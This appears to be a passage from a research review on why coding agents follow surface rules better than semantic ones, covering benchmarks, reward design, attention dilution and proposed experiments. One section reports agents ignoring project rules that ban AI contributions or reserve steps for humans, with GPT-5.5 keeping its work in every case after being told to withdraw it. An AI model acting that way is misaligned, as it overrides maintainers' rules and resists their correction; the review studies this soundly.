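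*IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison. For each task in the benchmark, one program tests whether the code works and another tests whether it meets added constraints on, for example, style, variable names and algorithms. On the English tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working code 38.5% of the time but met the constraints only 22.6% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, a model known for using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the figures were 43.1% and about 20%. For the small Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, they were 16.7% and 14.4%.

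The strong models are much better than the small one at writing working code, but only somewhat better at meeting the constraints. We would expect this if developers mainly rewarded working code, but larger models may simply be better at programming. The two scores also aren't equally hard to achieve. In Shell scripts the order of the two scores reverses, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet meeting the constraints in 43% of tasks and writing working code in 36%.

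### Rules that tell an agent to stop

If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, it should be least likely to follow rules that prevent it from finishing. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 open-source projects. Some projects require contributors to disclose AI assistance or run certain checks. Others reserve a step for a human or ban AI contributions.

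The agents opened the relevant policy in only 3.5% of runs when unaided, so their low compliance in those runs is weak evidence of whether they would override a rule they knew. In another condition, the researchers quoted the rule in AGENTS.md. They also gave one round of feedback to agents that had broken a rule unaided, naming the rule and asking for a correction. The table shows the range across the four agents, and its last column covers only the runs that received feedback.

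| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose AI assistance | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | no estimate | 0–33% |
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

The agents usually added a missing step once someone pointed it out, but they rarely withdrew their work. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where it was told in feedback to withdraw. The results for leaving a step to a human are less certain because they come from nine or ten runs per agent.

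Rewarding models for finishing could produce this pattern. Suppose that of eight training attempts, five pass the tests, two fail and one stops because the project bans AI contributions. If only passing earns a point, stopping has an advantage of −1.29, the same as failing. Training then makes stopping less likely even where it was the right decision. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one coding model's training, notes that conventional reinforcement learning often gives incomplete or failed runs no reward.

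Pyatkin and colleagues found the reverse when they rewarded models for following constraints. When asked for a recipe that never repeats a word, many models prioritised the recipe, but models trained with their method tended to prioritise the constraint. After this training, the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When a task and a constraint conflict, which one a model prioritises thus seems to depend partly on which one training rewarded.

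However, this is still a hypothesis for coding agents, and Yang, He and Zhou present it as one. An agent may also put the user's request for a fix above a rule in a project file. The agents only prepared their contributions locally, so some may have left the decision to submit to the user. That possibility doesn't explain why they kept the work after receiving feedback to withdraw it, although the feedback also conflicted with the original request.

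A program can easily check whether an agent has left a contribution behind, so an inability to check can't explain the failures. If training is responsible, the cause is what developers chose to reward.

### Verifiers while the agent works

A verifier can improve compliance even if training never used it. Sharma had GPT-5.2 work on 300 coding tasks in three conditions. With only the instruction file, 67.0% of the final patches were free of violations. When a critic model reviewed each patch and the agent could revise it up to five times, the figure was 50.3%. With the same number of revisions but feedback from executable checks, it was 88.3%.

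The 50.3% is doubtful. For patches revised after the critic's feedback, the results table gives the same figures under the executable checks as under the critic's own review: 151 clean patches out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations. Two such different scoring methods are unlikely to match so exactly, so the 50.3% may be the critic's score. If so, the critique helped, because the critic rated only 29% of the patches made without feedback as clean. The comparison between 67.0% and 88.3% doesn't have this problem, but it favours executable feedback because the same checks supplied the feedback and scored the patches.

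With executable feedback, violations of rules about commands and architecture disappeared. The only remaining violations were of rules about the source code itself, which cover surface constraints such as style, naming and the use of particular functions. These violations may have persisted because each new line is another chance to break a style rule.

None of this shows what training did, because the model had the same parameters in all three conditions. The differences came from the feedback it received while working, and a model without any reinforcement learning might have improved just as much. The result does suggest another reason people think models obey checkable rules. Many projects run style checkers and tests while an agent works, and the agent corrects what they report. A developer who sees only the final code could easily think the model followed the rules without that feedback.

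### What should change between checkpoints

Developers can now also use rewards that a program can't compute. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a general move towards rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model can score. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model writes a rubric for each coding issue, and the rubric can include semantic constraints such as preserving an invariant (a condition that must always hold). *PrismaCoder* (2026) uses rubrics to reward code that produces visual output such as images, and gives no reward to code that fails to run. Wang and colleagues trained a critic on 24 features of how agents behave with users, and this critic can also supply rewards. These methods could narrow the gap between surface and semantic constraints, but only if the scorers are accurate enough.

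AI laboratories disclose little about their mix of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the developers of the most complex models haven't published full details of their training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* is a partial exception, describing separate rewards for completing the task and for standard behaviour, along with incentives for failed runs. For models such as Claude and GPT, outsiders can't tell how often training rewarded following a naming rule or respecting a module boundary.

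Researchers can still test the explanation on open models by comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. If training rewards only surface constraints, the gap between surface and semantic compliance should grow. If training also rewards semantic constraints reliably, the gap should narrow. Comparing log-odds as well as percentages would help, because compliance that starts near 100% has little room to rise in percentage terms.

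Two semantic constraints, non-mutation and the repeated-call rule, could be used to test this. The same before-and-after comparison checks non-mutation in thousands of functions, whereas the repeated-call rule needs a new test for each operation. If reinforcement learning favours rules that are easier to check, training with the non-mutation check should improve compliance with that rule more than with the repeated-call rule. If both improved equally, the training would have taught the model to follow instructions in general, and whether each rule had a verifier would matter much less.

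## Does attention to an instruction fade over a long output?

Training affects how strongly a model responds to a rule in general, but that response could still weaken during a task. By the time a coding agent reaches its last file, it may have read and written tens of thousands of tokens since it loaded the project's rules. The rules are still in its context, but they may receive a smaller share of its attention. If this dilution makes the model less likely to follow the rules, violations should become more common later in the output.

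### The arithmetic of dilution

A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads. Each head gives every earlier token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

weight of a token = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all tokens so far)

Suppose an instruction is 30 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 3 higher than each of *N* other tokens. Each instruction token then gets e³ (about 20) times the weight of any other token, so the instruction's share of the attention is about 600 ÷ (600 + *N*).

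| Other tokens (*N*) | Instruction's share | Extra score needed to keep the share at 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 2.3 |
| 30,000 | 2.0% | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 4.6 |

The extra score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which *N* grows, so thirty times as much text needs a score 3.4 higher. A trained model may well have heads that achieve this. A head that scored the instruction 10 higher than everything else would still give it 96% of the weight among 30,000 other tokens. The amount of dilution therefore depends on the model's learned scores as well as the length of the text.

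Xiang (2026) proves in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, a prompt's influence on the model's internal state must eventually shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models, though, the scores vary so widely that the guarantee only applies once the text is more than ten million times as long as the prompt. So we can't infer from the theorem whether a rule fades within a coding session.

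### Attention weight and influence

The share of attention is also only a rough guide to how much an instruction affects the output. Trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is, and this weight carries little information about the instruction. Information from the instruction can also reach the current token indirectly, through intervening tokens that encode some of its content. And a model can attend to an instruction without obeying it, as in Rana's experiment with banned words.

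Xiang measured influence more directly by giving two copies of a small model different prompts followed by the same human-written text, so any remaining difference in their internal states had to come from the prompts. In trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, that difference shrank roughly as *t*^−0.6 beyond the first layers, where *t* is the length of the text after the prompt. Making the text ten times longer reduced the difference to about a quarter, whereas a 1/*t* decline would have reduced it to a tenth. The difference faded at much the same rate whether the prompts differed by a single word or were unrelated sentences.

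Using the same text after both prompts removes an indirect effect of the prompt that matters in practice. When a model writes its own text, the prompt shapes that text, which then influences what follows. A model told to use camelCase soon has a file full of camelCase names, and it can continue in that style even if it attends little to the original rule.

### A required comment in 1,650 coding sessions

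*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on coding agents. Claude Code received a CLAUDE.md file requiring every new or modified function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. After each session, a program parsed the changed TypeScript code and checked the first line of each of these functions. The study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

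A program can check this surface constraint exactly, and any model can meet it. Like the owner comment discussed earlier, it has no competing habit to override. Without the CLAUDE.md file, the comment appeared in none of the 524 functions in the main set of sessions, and in none of 1,669 across all the models and projects tested. With the file, the models still fell far short of full compliance.

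McMillan varied four features of the instruction files:

| Feature | Conditions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with further files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Conflicting rule in AGENTS.md | absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

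None of these features had a detectable effect. In a Bayesian analysis, the data on length and conflict were ten to twenty times more likely under no effect than under the alternative tested. The results for position and number of files are weaker and do not rule out differences of up to about six points. The lack of a detectable effect from conflict is surprising, because the conflicting rule prohibited comments inside function bodies.

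Compliance did change within sessions. On average, the odds that a function had the comment fell by 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 6.3%). If the first function complied 80% of the time, this rate would bring compliance down to 69% by the eleventh function and 56% by the twenty-first. But the average conceals large differences between the five tasks:

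| Task | Functions per session | Compliance | Change in odds per further function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-check endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% | not measurable |
| Button component | 1.2 | 84.4% | not measurable |
| Login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | no detectable linear trend |
| Sidebar refactor | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |
| Analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |

The agent left out the comment about one time in six even when it wrote a single function, so attention fading over a long output can't explain those omissions.

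McMillan noticed the decline while examining the data and had not planned to test for it. It is too large to be a chance fluctuation in these sessions, but a researcher who looks at many patterns is likely to report the most striking one, so the decline may be smaller elsewhere. McMillan asks for an independent replication before anyone treats it as robust. In the same study, the odds also fell with Claude Opus 4.6 (by 2.9% per function) and on a second, larger codebase (by 6.6%), which offers some reassurance.

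Claude Opus 4.7 complied in 82% of functions under the standard configuration, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet. But it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with reasoning on by default, so the higher rate could come from the model, the software or the reasoning. A quarter of its sessions also produced a question instead of code.

### What simple dilution doesn't explain

A longer instruction file should dilute attention just as a longer output does, because the softmax sums over all tokens, wherever they come from. McMillan estimates that 250 lines take two to three thousand tokens, so going from 25 lines to 500 adds roughly 4,500. If each function, with the code and tool output around it, adds 300 tokens to the context, the longer file adds as much text as 15 functions. If the added text caused the 5.6% decline per function, compliance should have dropped from 60% with the short file to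 about 39% with the long one, but it was 64%. Even at 1,000 tokens per function, compliance should have dropped to about 54%.

This comparison assumes that a line of padding attracts as much attention as a line of code. If recent code attracts much more, the long file would matter less, and the cause would be partly the amount of text and partly something about the code the agent has just written.

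The decline on the dashboard task also looks too steep. In this task, compliance in component files, which define parts of the page such as a chart or a menu, fell from 98% to 14%:

| Component files in | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |
| Sidebar refactor | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Analytics dashboard | 98% | 66% | 14% |

Suppose the context grew from 20,000 to 30,000 tokens over the dashboard session. In the softmax example, the instruction's share would fall from 2.9% to 2.0%, a loss of about a third. To cut compliance from 98% to 14%, that loss would have to lower the log-odds of compliance by 5.7, more than most instructions in the earlier experiments raised them.

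Compliance in the login task's component files recovered late in the session, even though the context kept growing. In all three tasks, page and layout files stayed highly compliant while many component files did not. A component function and a page function written at the same point in a session have the same amount of text before them, so dilution alone would not produce a difference between them. The file types may differ in their default idioms and in the length and purpose of their functions. McMillan found that the mix of functions changed considerably during a session, so part of the apparent fading may come from the agent moving on to functions where it tends to omit the comment.

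*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working in real projects followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. The study used scripts to check instructions from context files against the commits that agents made in the same projects, drawing on a collection of 268 repositories and 6,541 commits. If gradual fading caused most violations, many instructions should fall in between, because agents would follow them early in a session and drop them later. The sharp split fits better with differences between the rules themselves, such as whether agents would have complied anyway. However, a commit may contain only a little code, so these data can't rule out fading in unusually long sessions.

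### Does the model copy its own omissions?

Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context. Once an agent leaves out `// @tracked`, its recent context includes an example of a function without the comment, and each further omission adds another. Compliance could therefore fall during a session even if attention to the instruction stayed constant.

Copying the surrounding code would explain several of McMillan's results. A longer CLAUDE.md adds no functions without the comment, so it should not lower compliance. The sidebar refactor had the lowest compliance of the five tasks. It was the only task that mainly changed existing code, and none of the functions in that code had the comment. Compliance was also 11 points lower on the larger codebase, which was also full of functions without the comment. Similarly, models' use of deprecated library calls depended on the surrounding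 code. But the larger codebase may also have put more text into the context, and the sidebar task differed from the others in many other ways.

McMillan reports that 756 of the 1,150 main sessions contained at least one omission, with the first typically at the fourth function. The figures by task imply that at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the longer tasks contained an omission, so nearly all the sessions without one were on the two short tasks. If each function in the longer tasks had complied independently at the average rate of 62%, the first omission would typically have come at the second function. The early functions therefore complied more often than average, as expected under either fading or copying.

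After the first omission, 55.0% of functions still had the comment, which rules out a simple collapse where every later function omits it too. The figure doesn't show whether the first omission made later ones more likely, because every function before it complied by definition and the sessions that omitted the comment early may have differed from the start. An experiment could distinguish copying from dilution by controlling whether the earlier functions have the comment. If they all do, copying should keep compliance high, while dilution should still lower it.

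Copying can't be the full explanation, because it requires a first omission to copy and doesn't explain why the login task's component files recovered. But unlike simple dilution, it fits the null result for file length.

### Drift in conversations

Researchers noticed instructions fading in chatbots before they studied the effect in coding agents. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At every round they asked one copy a test question and used a program to check whether the answer still followed its prompt. Over eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other chatbot's, which it could only have picked up from the conversation, so the effect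 resembles copying more than forgetting. *Rhea* (2025) also reports a rapid decline over successive turns in standard models, and McMillan cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, as showing that models follow instructions less well in longer contexts.

In the same study, Li, Liu and colleagues also found evidence against dilution within a single output. They tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B across twelve conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply when the other speaker's text arrived. If attention had spread evenly over all the tokens, the share would have fallen throughout. They attribute the pattern to the model's own text staying close to the prompt in its internal representation, while outside text introduces new directions. They prove this only for a simplified model, and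 a single head may not be typical.

If coding agents behave the same way, attention to a rule should drop mainly when the agent reads files and command output, and less while it writes code. Compliance would then depend more on how much the agent had read since loading the rule than on how many functions it had written. McMillan counted functions, so the analysis doesn't show which matters more.

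### Forcing more attention onto the instruction

If fading attention causes violations, restoring the attention should prevent them. Li and colleagues tried this with a method called split-softmax. At each step, it replaces the system prompt's share of attention, π, with π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so the total stays at 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 2% becomes 14%. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions more consistently over longer conversations, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell as the intervention grew stronger.

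Xiang tested an adjustment that matches the arithmetic of dilution more closely, raising the instruction's attention scores in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. A mild version improved compliance, but it slightly worsened the model's predictions and made the model echo the instruction. In conversations with several turns, however, the adjustment worked no better than raising the scores by a constant equal to its average. The benefit therefore seems to come from extra attention in general rather than from offsetting the decline.

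This weakens steering as evidence for dilution, because extra attention may help a model follow a rule that it would have neglected at any output length. Steering would support dilution if it helped little at the start of an output and much more at the end. Neither study tested this with code.

### When reasoning gets in the way

Reasoning before writing code puts more text between the instruction and the answer. If that extra text dilutes attention to the instruction, reasoning should make the model less likely to follow it, although restating the rules along the way might help.

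In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), Li, Yu and colleagues compared models with and without an instruction to think step by step. With the instruction, Llama-3-8B's score on IFEval dropped from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86.5% to 79.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%, and Mixtral-8x7B's rose from 53.0% to 56.4%. Nearly all the models also did worse on ComplexBench, whose instructions combine several dependent constraints, but the losses were often small.

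The researchers then read the cases where reasoning had changed the outcome. Reasoning tended to help with formats, such as valid JSON, and with exact wording, such as using 15 capitalised words or a rare letter six times. That agrees with the Taboo experiment, where reasoning helped a model avoid banned words. Reasoning tended to hurt when the model concentrated on the content and neglected a word limit or a lower-case requirement, or when it added something helpful but forbidden, such as an explanation after what was supposed to be only a quotation. Both groups are mainly surface constraints, so reasoning doesn't simply favour one kind of constraint over the other.

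To find out why, Li, Yu and colleagues measured "constraint attention". They used GPT-4o to pick out the words in the prompt that stated each constraint, then averaged the attention these words received across all heads and layers while the tested model wrote its answer. Reasoning lowered this average in most cases, and lowered it more where it led to additional violations. They measured this only in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

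The softmax would produce the general drop whenever text is added, so the drop is weak evidence that the model had neglected the constraints. The larger drop in the failures is more informative, though it could have come from the model focusing on something else. Across 13 models, the length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with its effect on IFEval (−0.18 to 0.15). If dilution caused the harm, longer reasoning should have been more harmful, unless it also restated the constraints more often. The content of the reasoning apparently mattered more than its length.

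### Why would semantic constraints fade faster?

The arithmetic so far applies to surface and semantic constraints alike. An instruction's share of attention depends on its length, its attention scores and the amount of other text. "Use camelCase" and "do not mutate the input" are about equally long, and additional text would dilute attention to both by the same factor. The best evidence of fading in code concerns a surface constraint.

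A lower attention score for semantic constraints wouldn't be enough to make them fade much faster. The start of a line that will change an order is less directly connected to the mutation rule than a variable name is to a naming rule. Suppose the mutation rule scored only 1 above the other tokens, instead of 3. Its share of attention would be 7.5% at 1,000 tokens and 0.3% at 30,000, compared with 38% and 2.0% for the naming rule, so the two shares would shrink by broadly similar factors. Poor matching between the rule and the code could therefore produce a gap between the two kinds of constraint in short outputs as well as long ones.

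Fading attention to the instruction can explain a growing gap between surface and semantic compliance only if compliant code can replace the instruction for surface constraints. After the model has written ten camelCase names, the file shows which style to use. A function that doesn't mutate its input looks like any other function, so ten of them give little hint that a rule exists, and the model would have to refer back to the instruction each time.

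The assumption is plausible, but some semantic constraints leave visible traces in the code and some surface constraints don't. The repeated-call rule is semantic, but complying with it leaves a record of past charges. A ban on a particular library is a surface constraint that leaves no trace, because code without the library doesn't show that anyone forbade it. Visible traces can also reduce compliance if the model copies earlier functions that break the rule. Compliance with surface constraints might therefore hold steady or collapse, depending on whether the first few functions follow them.

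None of these studies compared how compliance with surface and semantic constraints declines. Even if compliance with semantic constraints does fade faster in long agent sessions, diluted attention can't explain much of the gap already seen in benchmarks. The small models' gap in MultiCodeIF appeared on short tasks with the instruction close by.

### What a reminder should do

If dilution occurs, compliance within a session should fall as the output grows and recover when someone repeats the rule. McMillan's results match the first prediction on two of the three longer tasks.

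The second prediction is less straightforward because, in the softmax example, repeating the instruction once at 30,000 tokens raises its total share of attention only from 2.0% to 3.9%. Restoring the original 38% would take 30 copies. If a single reminder restored compliance, it would probably be because the model gives recent text higher attention scores or because the reminder interrupts a run of copied omissions.

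The evidence on reminders is indirect. When Li and colleagues repeated the system prompt before the other speaker's messages, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted less, and the method outperformed split-softmax in the later turns. In 112 of McMillan's main sessions, the agent mentioned the `// @tracked` rule in its own text, which may have acted as a reminder. In those sessions, 72.0% of functions complied, compared with 62.8% in the rest, but agents that mentioned the rule may have been more likely to follow it anyway.

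Asking a model to check its answer against the instruction is a stronger kind of reminder. Li, Yu and colleagues did this after the model had reasoned and answered, and IFEval scores rose from 79.5% to 87.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 57.7% to 74.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. But most models did worse on ComplexBench, which includes semantic constraints. Even when reminded of a rule, a model still has to judge correctly whether its answer complies.

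McMillan recommends using hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, to bring a rule back into the context during a session. The study didn't test hooks.

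## Which explanations make different predictions, and how could they be tested?

Benchmark averages can't show which explanation is right, because surface constraints tend to be local, in line with default habits, easy to reward and quick to satisfy at the same time, as the docstring rule illustrates.

Suppose models always obey rules that match their default habits and obey 60% of rules that oppose them, whether the rules are surface or semantic. If 20% of a benchmark's surface constraints and 60% of its semantic ones oppose those habits, average compliance will be 92% for surface constraints and 76% for semantic ones. The 16-point gap comes entirely from how many constraints of each type oppose the model's habits. But the same averages would appear if models obeyed the other constraints every time and these 20% and 60% shares only 60% of the time because violations were hard to see, or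 because training had not rewarded compliance. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it changes one property and holds the others fixed.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists six such experiments. In the first four rows, each cell gives the expected effect on compliance. The fifth row gives the effect on the gap between program-checkable rules and other rules, and the sixth compares two groups of rules directly. An asterisk marks a prediction that an existing result supports, and the last column rates the evidence.

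| Manipulation | Token-local checkability | Default habits | Training rewards | Attention dilution | Vagueness and difficulty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the camelCase rule from Python to Java | No change | Rises* | No change | No change | No change | By analogy only |
| Widen the span needed to see a violation | Falls* | No change | No change | No change at equal length | Falls* | Good, but from prose |
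| Let the model revise its finished code | Rises most for wide-span rules | Little change | No clear prediction | Rises most for late code | Rises for hard rules | Mixed |
| Repeat the rule partway through the output | No change | No change | No change | Rises* | No change | Weak, mostly from chatbots |
| Reward only program-checkable rules in training | Gap unchanged | Gap unchanged unless habits shift | Gap widens* | Gap unchanged | Gap unchanged | One small study of prose |
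| Compare wide-span rules a program can check with local rules only a judge can score | Local rules do better | Equal if habits match | Program-checkable rules do better | Equal at the same position | Program-checkable rules do better | None |

The clearest tests are moving the camelCase rule to Java and repeating a rule partway through, because for each test only one explanation predicts a change.

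Widening the span of code a rule depends on can't separate token-local checkability from difficulty, because it also makes the rule harder to follow. A follow-up test like the one in *CODEALIGNBENCH*, where the model only has to apply the rule to finished code, could show whether the model can apply it at all. If it can, the wider span is a more likely reason for the original failure.

In the last row, the reward and vagueness explanations predict the same result, because "Choose names that a new colleague would understand" is both hard for a program to reward and vague. Local rules that need a judge but have a fairly definite answer, such as "the first line of each docstring must say what the function returns", would separate the two explanations better. The test would also need an accurate judge, which seems achievable. *Inverse IFEval* raised its judges' accuracy from 88% to 98% by choosing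 a model and prompt template for each type of instruction and adding scored examples.

### How far have existing experiments tested these predictions?

None of the studies discussed so far tested the same naming rule in two languages. The closest is Rana's experiment with banned words, which compared habits of different strengths but covered only one-word answers from one small model.

The evidence on span is better. Xie and Lee's countdown made a length rule local, and compliance rose sharply for most models. In Vasileva's experiments, programs scored every rule, so differences in checkability can't explain why models did worse on rules with a wide span. Her control for difficulty shows only that prompts with many rules didn't contain harder rules than prompts with few, not that wide-span and narrow-span rules were equally hard.

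Planning, like revision, should help with wide-span rules, because a plan can settle choices that the whole text depends on. But in Vasileva's tests, planning didn't change how many rules models could handle before they failed most essays. Self-correction and taking the best of five attempts raised that number by only one or two. Revision also can't fix violations that the reviewing model misses. In Tang's test, Claude Opus reviewed code against its constraints and was more lenient than the pattern-matching scorer in 29 cases and stricter in 11.

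A smaller test by Tang provides some evidence on whether reminders help. One model wrote a design document, and a second model wrote code from it, either with the original constraints repeated or with the document alone. Claude Opus met 94.4% of the constraints in both conditions, while DeepSeek met 98.5% with the repetition and 95.8% without it. This is weak evidence against a benefit from repetition, since each condition had only about a dozen outputs and compliance was already near its maximum. The design document also paraphrased the constraints, so the second model received a reminder in both conditions.

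### A checkpoint comparison with different rewards

The training experiment by Peng and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of rewards, because they started several runs from the same Tülu model and changed only the source of the reward. IFEval contains only constraints that a program can check, while CFBench covers a broader range.

| Reward during training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
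| None (starting model) | 68.4% | 63% |
| Programs score the checkable constraints | 74.7% | 59% |
| Judge scores the other constraints | 76.2% | 73% |
| Judge scores all constraints | 81.7% | 70% |
| Programs and judge each score their own kind | 84.5% | 72% |

Rewards from programs alone raised the IFEval score by 6 points and lowered the CFBench score by 4. As the reward explanation predicts, the gap between the two widened, by about 0.5 in log-odds. When the judge scored only the other constraints, both scores rose by similar amounts, 0.4 on IFEval and 0.5 on CFBench.

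The results of training with the judge's rewards don't fit a strict version of the explanation, though. The judge's rewards improved compliance with program-checkable constraints slightly more than the programs' rewards did, even though the judge never scored such constraints. Training on one kind of constraint evidently helped with the other. The comparison is also uneven, because about 78% of the constraints in the training data needed the judge, so the programs had much less to reward. Peng and colleagues give one score for each benchmark without a margin of error, so a four-point fall on CFBench could partly be chance. A comparison on code would need equal numbers of both kinds of constraint and several training runs for each reward.

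*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning, a training stage that usually comes before reinforcement learning. The study measured how strongly models leaned towards Python or another programming language, depending on which one the prompt named. In all 15 settings, naming the language had a larger effect after tuning, by 12% on average. When the prompt named no language, models still leaned towards Python in 12 of the 15 settings, though much more weakly. Later training can therefore strengthen the response to an instruction without removing the underlying default. But the study tested only one kind of instruction, the choice of language, and didn't measure compliance with coding rules.

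### Can a model's trace show why it broke a rule?

Researchers can also sort violations by their apparent cause instead of changing the test conditions. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a language model assign each violation to exactly one category. The agent may have missed the constraint, misread a negation or condition, or understood the rule but prioritized working code. It may also have lacked the skill to comply, or followed the rule directly but broken it through a side effect of its code.

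Among these categories, unnoticed constraints match the attention dilution explanation, violations through side effects match wide span, and lack of skill matches difficulty. Training on unit tests might lead a model to put working code first, but a strong default habit could look the same. An agent's written record is a poor guide to what it noticed. In the sessions where McMillan's agents never mentioned the `// @tracked` rule, most functions still complied with it. A judge that assumes an agent missed any rule it didn't mention would therefore overestimate how often constraints go unnoticed. These labels would be more convincing if they predicted the effects of an intervention, for example if reminders mainly fixed violations labelled as unnoticed.

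### The same rule in four wordings

Any experiment that compares constraints also has to control their wording. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added a single rule to the instruction files of 86 coding tasks from ten repositories. As in McMillan's study, it required a marker comment, here `# @tracked`, in every function that the agent added or changed. They wrote it in four ways:

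- Prescriptive: add the comment to every function you add or modify.
- Explanatory: the same instruction, followed by the reason that an audit system uses the comment.
- Conditional: if you add or modify a function, add the comment.
- Prohibitive: never add or modify a function without the comment.

The table gives the share of sessions in which every relevant function had the comment.

| Model | Prescriptive | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
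|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

None of the four explanations predicts the 54-point difference between the prescriptive and prohibitive wordings for Sonnet 5. Every version required the same comment in the same position, a program checked for it in the same way, and no habit competes with it. Vagueness is also an unlikely cause, since every version specifies the exact comment and where it goes. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook conditional rules more easily because they first have to judge whether the condition applies.

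The experiment tested only one sentence for each style, so the result for the prohibitive style may be due to the wording of its sentence, which is close to a double negative. Scoring whole sessions can also exaggerate differences. An agent that independently adds the comment to each function 90% of the time would pass only 59% of sessions with five functions. Still, the result limits what we can conclude from Tang's finding that wording made no difference, because Tang varied the length of the constraints but not their grammatical form.

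Wording could easily distort a comparison between surface and semantic constraints. "Use camelCase" is a positive instruction, while "do not mutate the input" is a prohibition. If models follow prohibitions less often, they would obey the naming rule more reliably even if the difference between surface and semantic constraints had no effect. A fair experiment should phrase both kinds of rule the same way and use several wordings of each.

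### A factorial experiment on the orders function

A factorial experiment varies several properties at once and tests their combinations. McMillan's study used this design, but all four factors concerned the instruction files and the target rule was always the same, so it can't show whether a constraint's form or the model's default habits matter more. Comparing them requires constraints that differ in both.

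The orders example could provide them if the function has to return one record per order, including the total. The model could create new records or write the totals into the orders it received. The experiment would then use four rules:

| | Matches the likely default | Opposes the likely default |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Write names in snake_case | Write names in camelCase |
| Semantic | Return new records and leave the orders as they were | Write each total into its order and return those same orders |

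The same verifier checks both rules in each row, but code that passes one rule fails the other. Names use a pattern match, and mutation uses a before-and-after test, which would also have to check whether the returned records are the original orders. All four rules are definite, easy for a capable model and phrased as direct instructions, so vagueness, difficulty and wording should matter little. The repeated-call rule is less suitable because models have no competing habit and each operation needs its own test.

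To vary the position, the prompt could ask for a file of 20 functions with the orders function either first or last. The other 19 would be small utilities whose names and arguments the prompt fixes, chosen so that the rules don't apply to them. This gives the model no earlier violations to copy. It also avoids a problem in McMillan's data, where the kinds of function changed during a session. Each output would test only one of the four rules, so testing each rule in both positions gives eight conditions.

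Fixing the number of functions keeps the meaning of "late" consistent across rules, since an instruction can change how much code a model writes. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), telling 14 models to write no comments shortened their code by 22% on average, but the effect ranged from a 59% reduction for one model to a 46% increase for another.

### Measuring the habit and fitting the model

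The labels "matches" and "opposes" are guesses until someone runs the same prompts without the rules. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, comments made up 22.7% of the code when models had no ban on comments and 6.3% when they were told to write none. Without the baseline, the 6.3% would look like poor compliance.

In the orders experiment, each uninstructed output could be scored for both naming and mutation, so 200 outputs per position would cover all four rules. If none of the 200 used camelCase, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so token probabilities would again be the better measure if an open model provides them.

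The researcher could then fit a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of compliance as a sum of effects:

log-odds of compliance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × semantic + *b*₂ × habit + *b*₃ × late + *b*₄ × (semantic × habit) + *b*₅ × (semantic × late)

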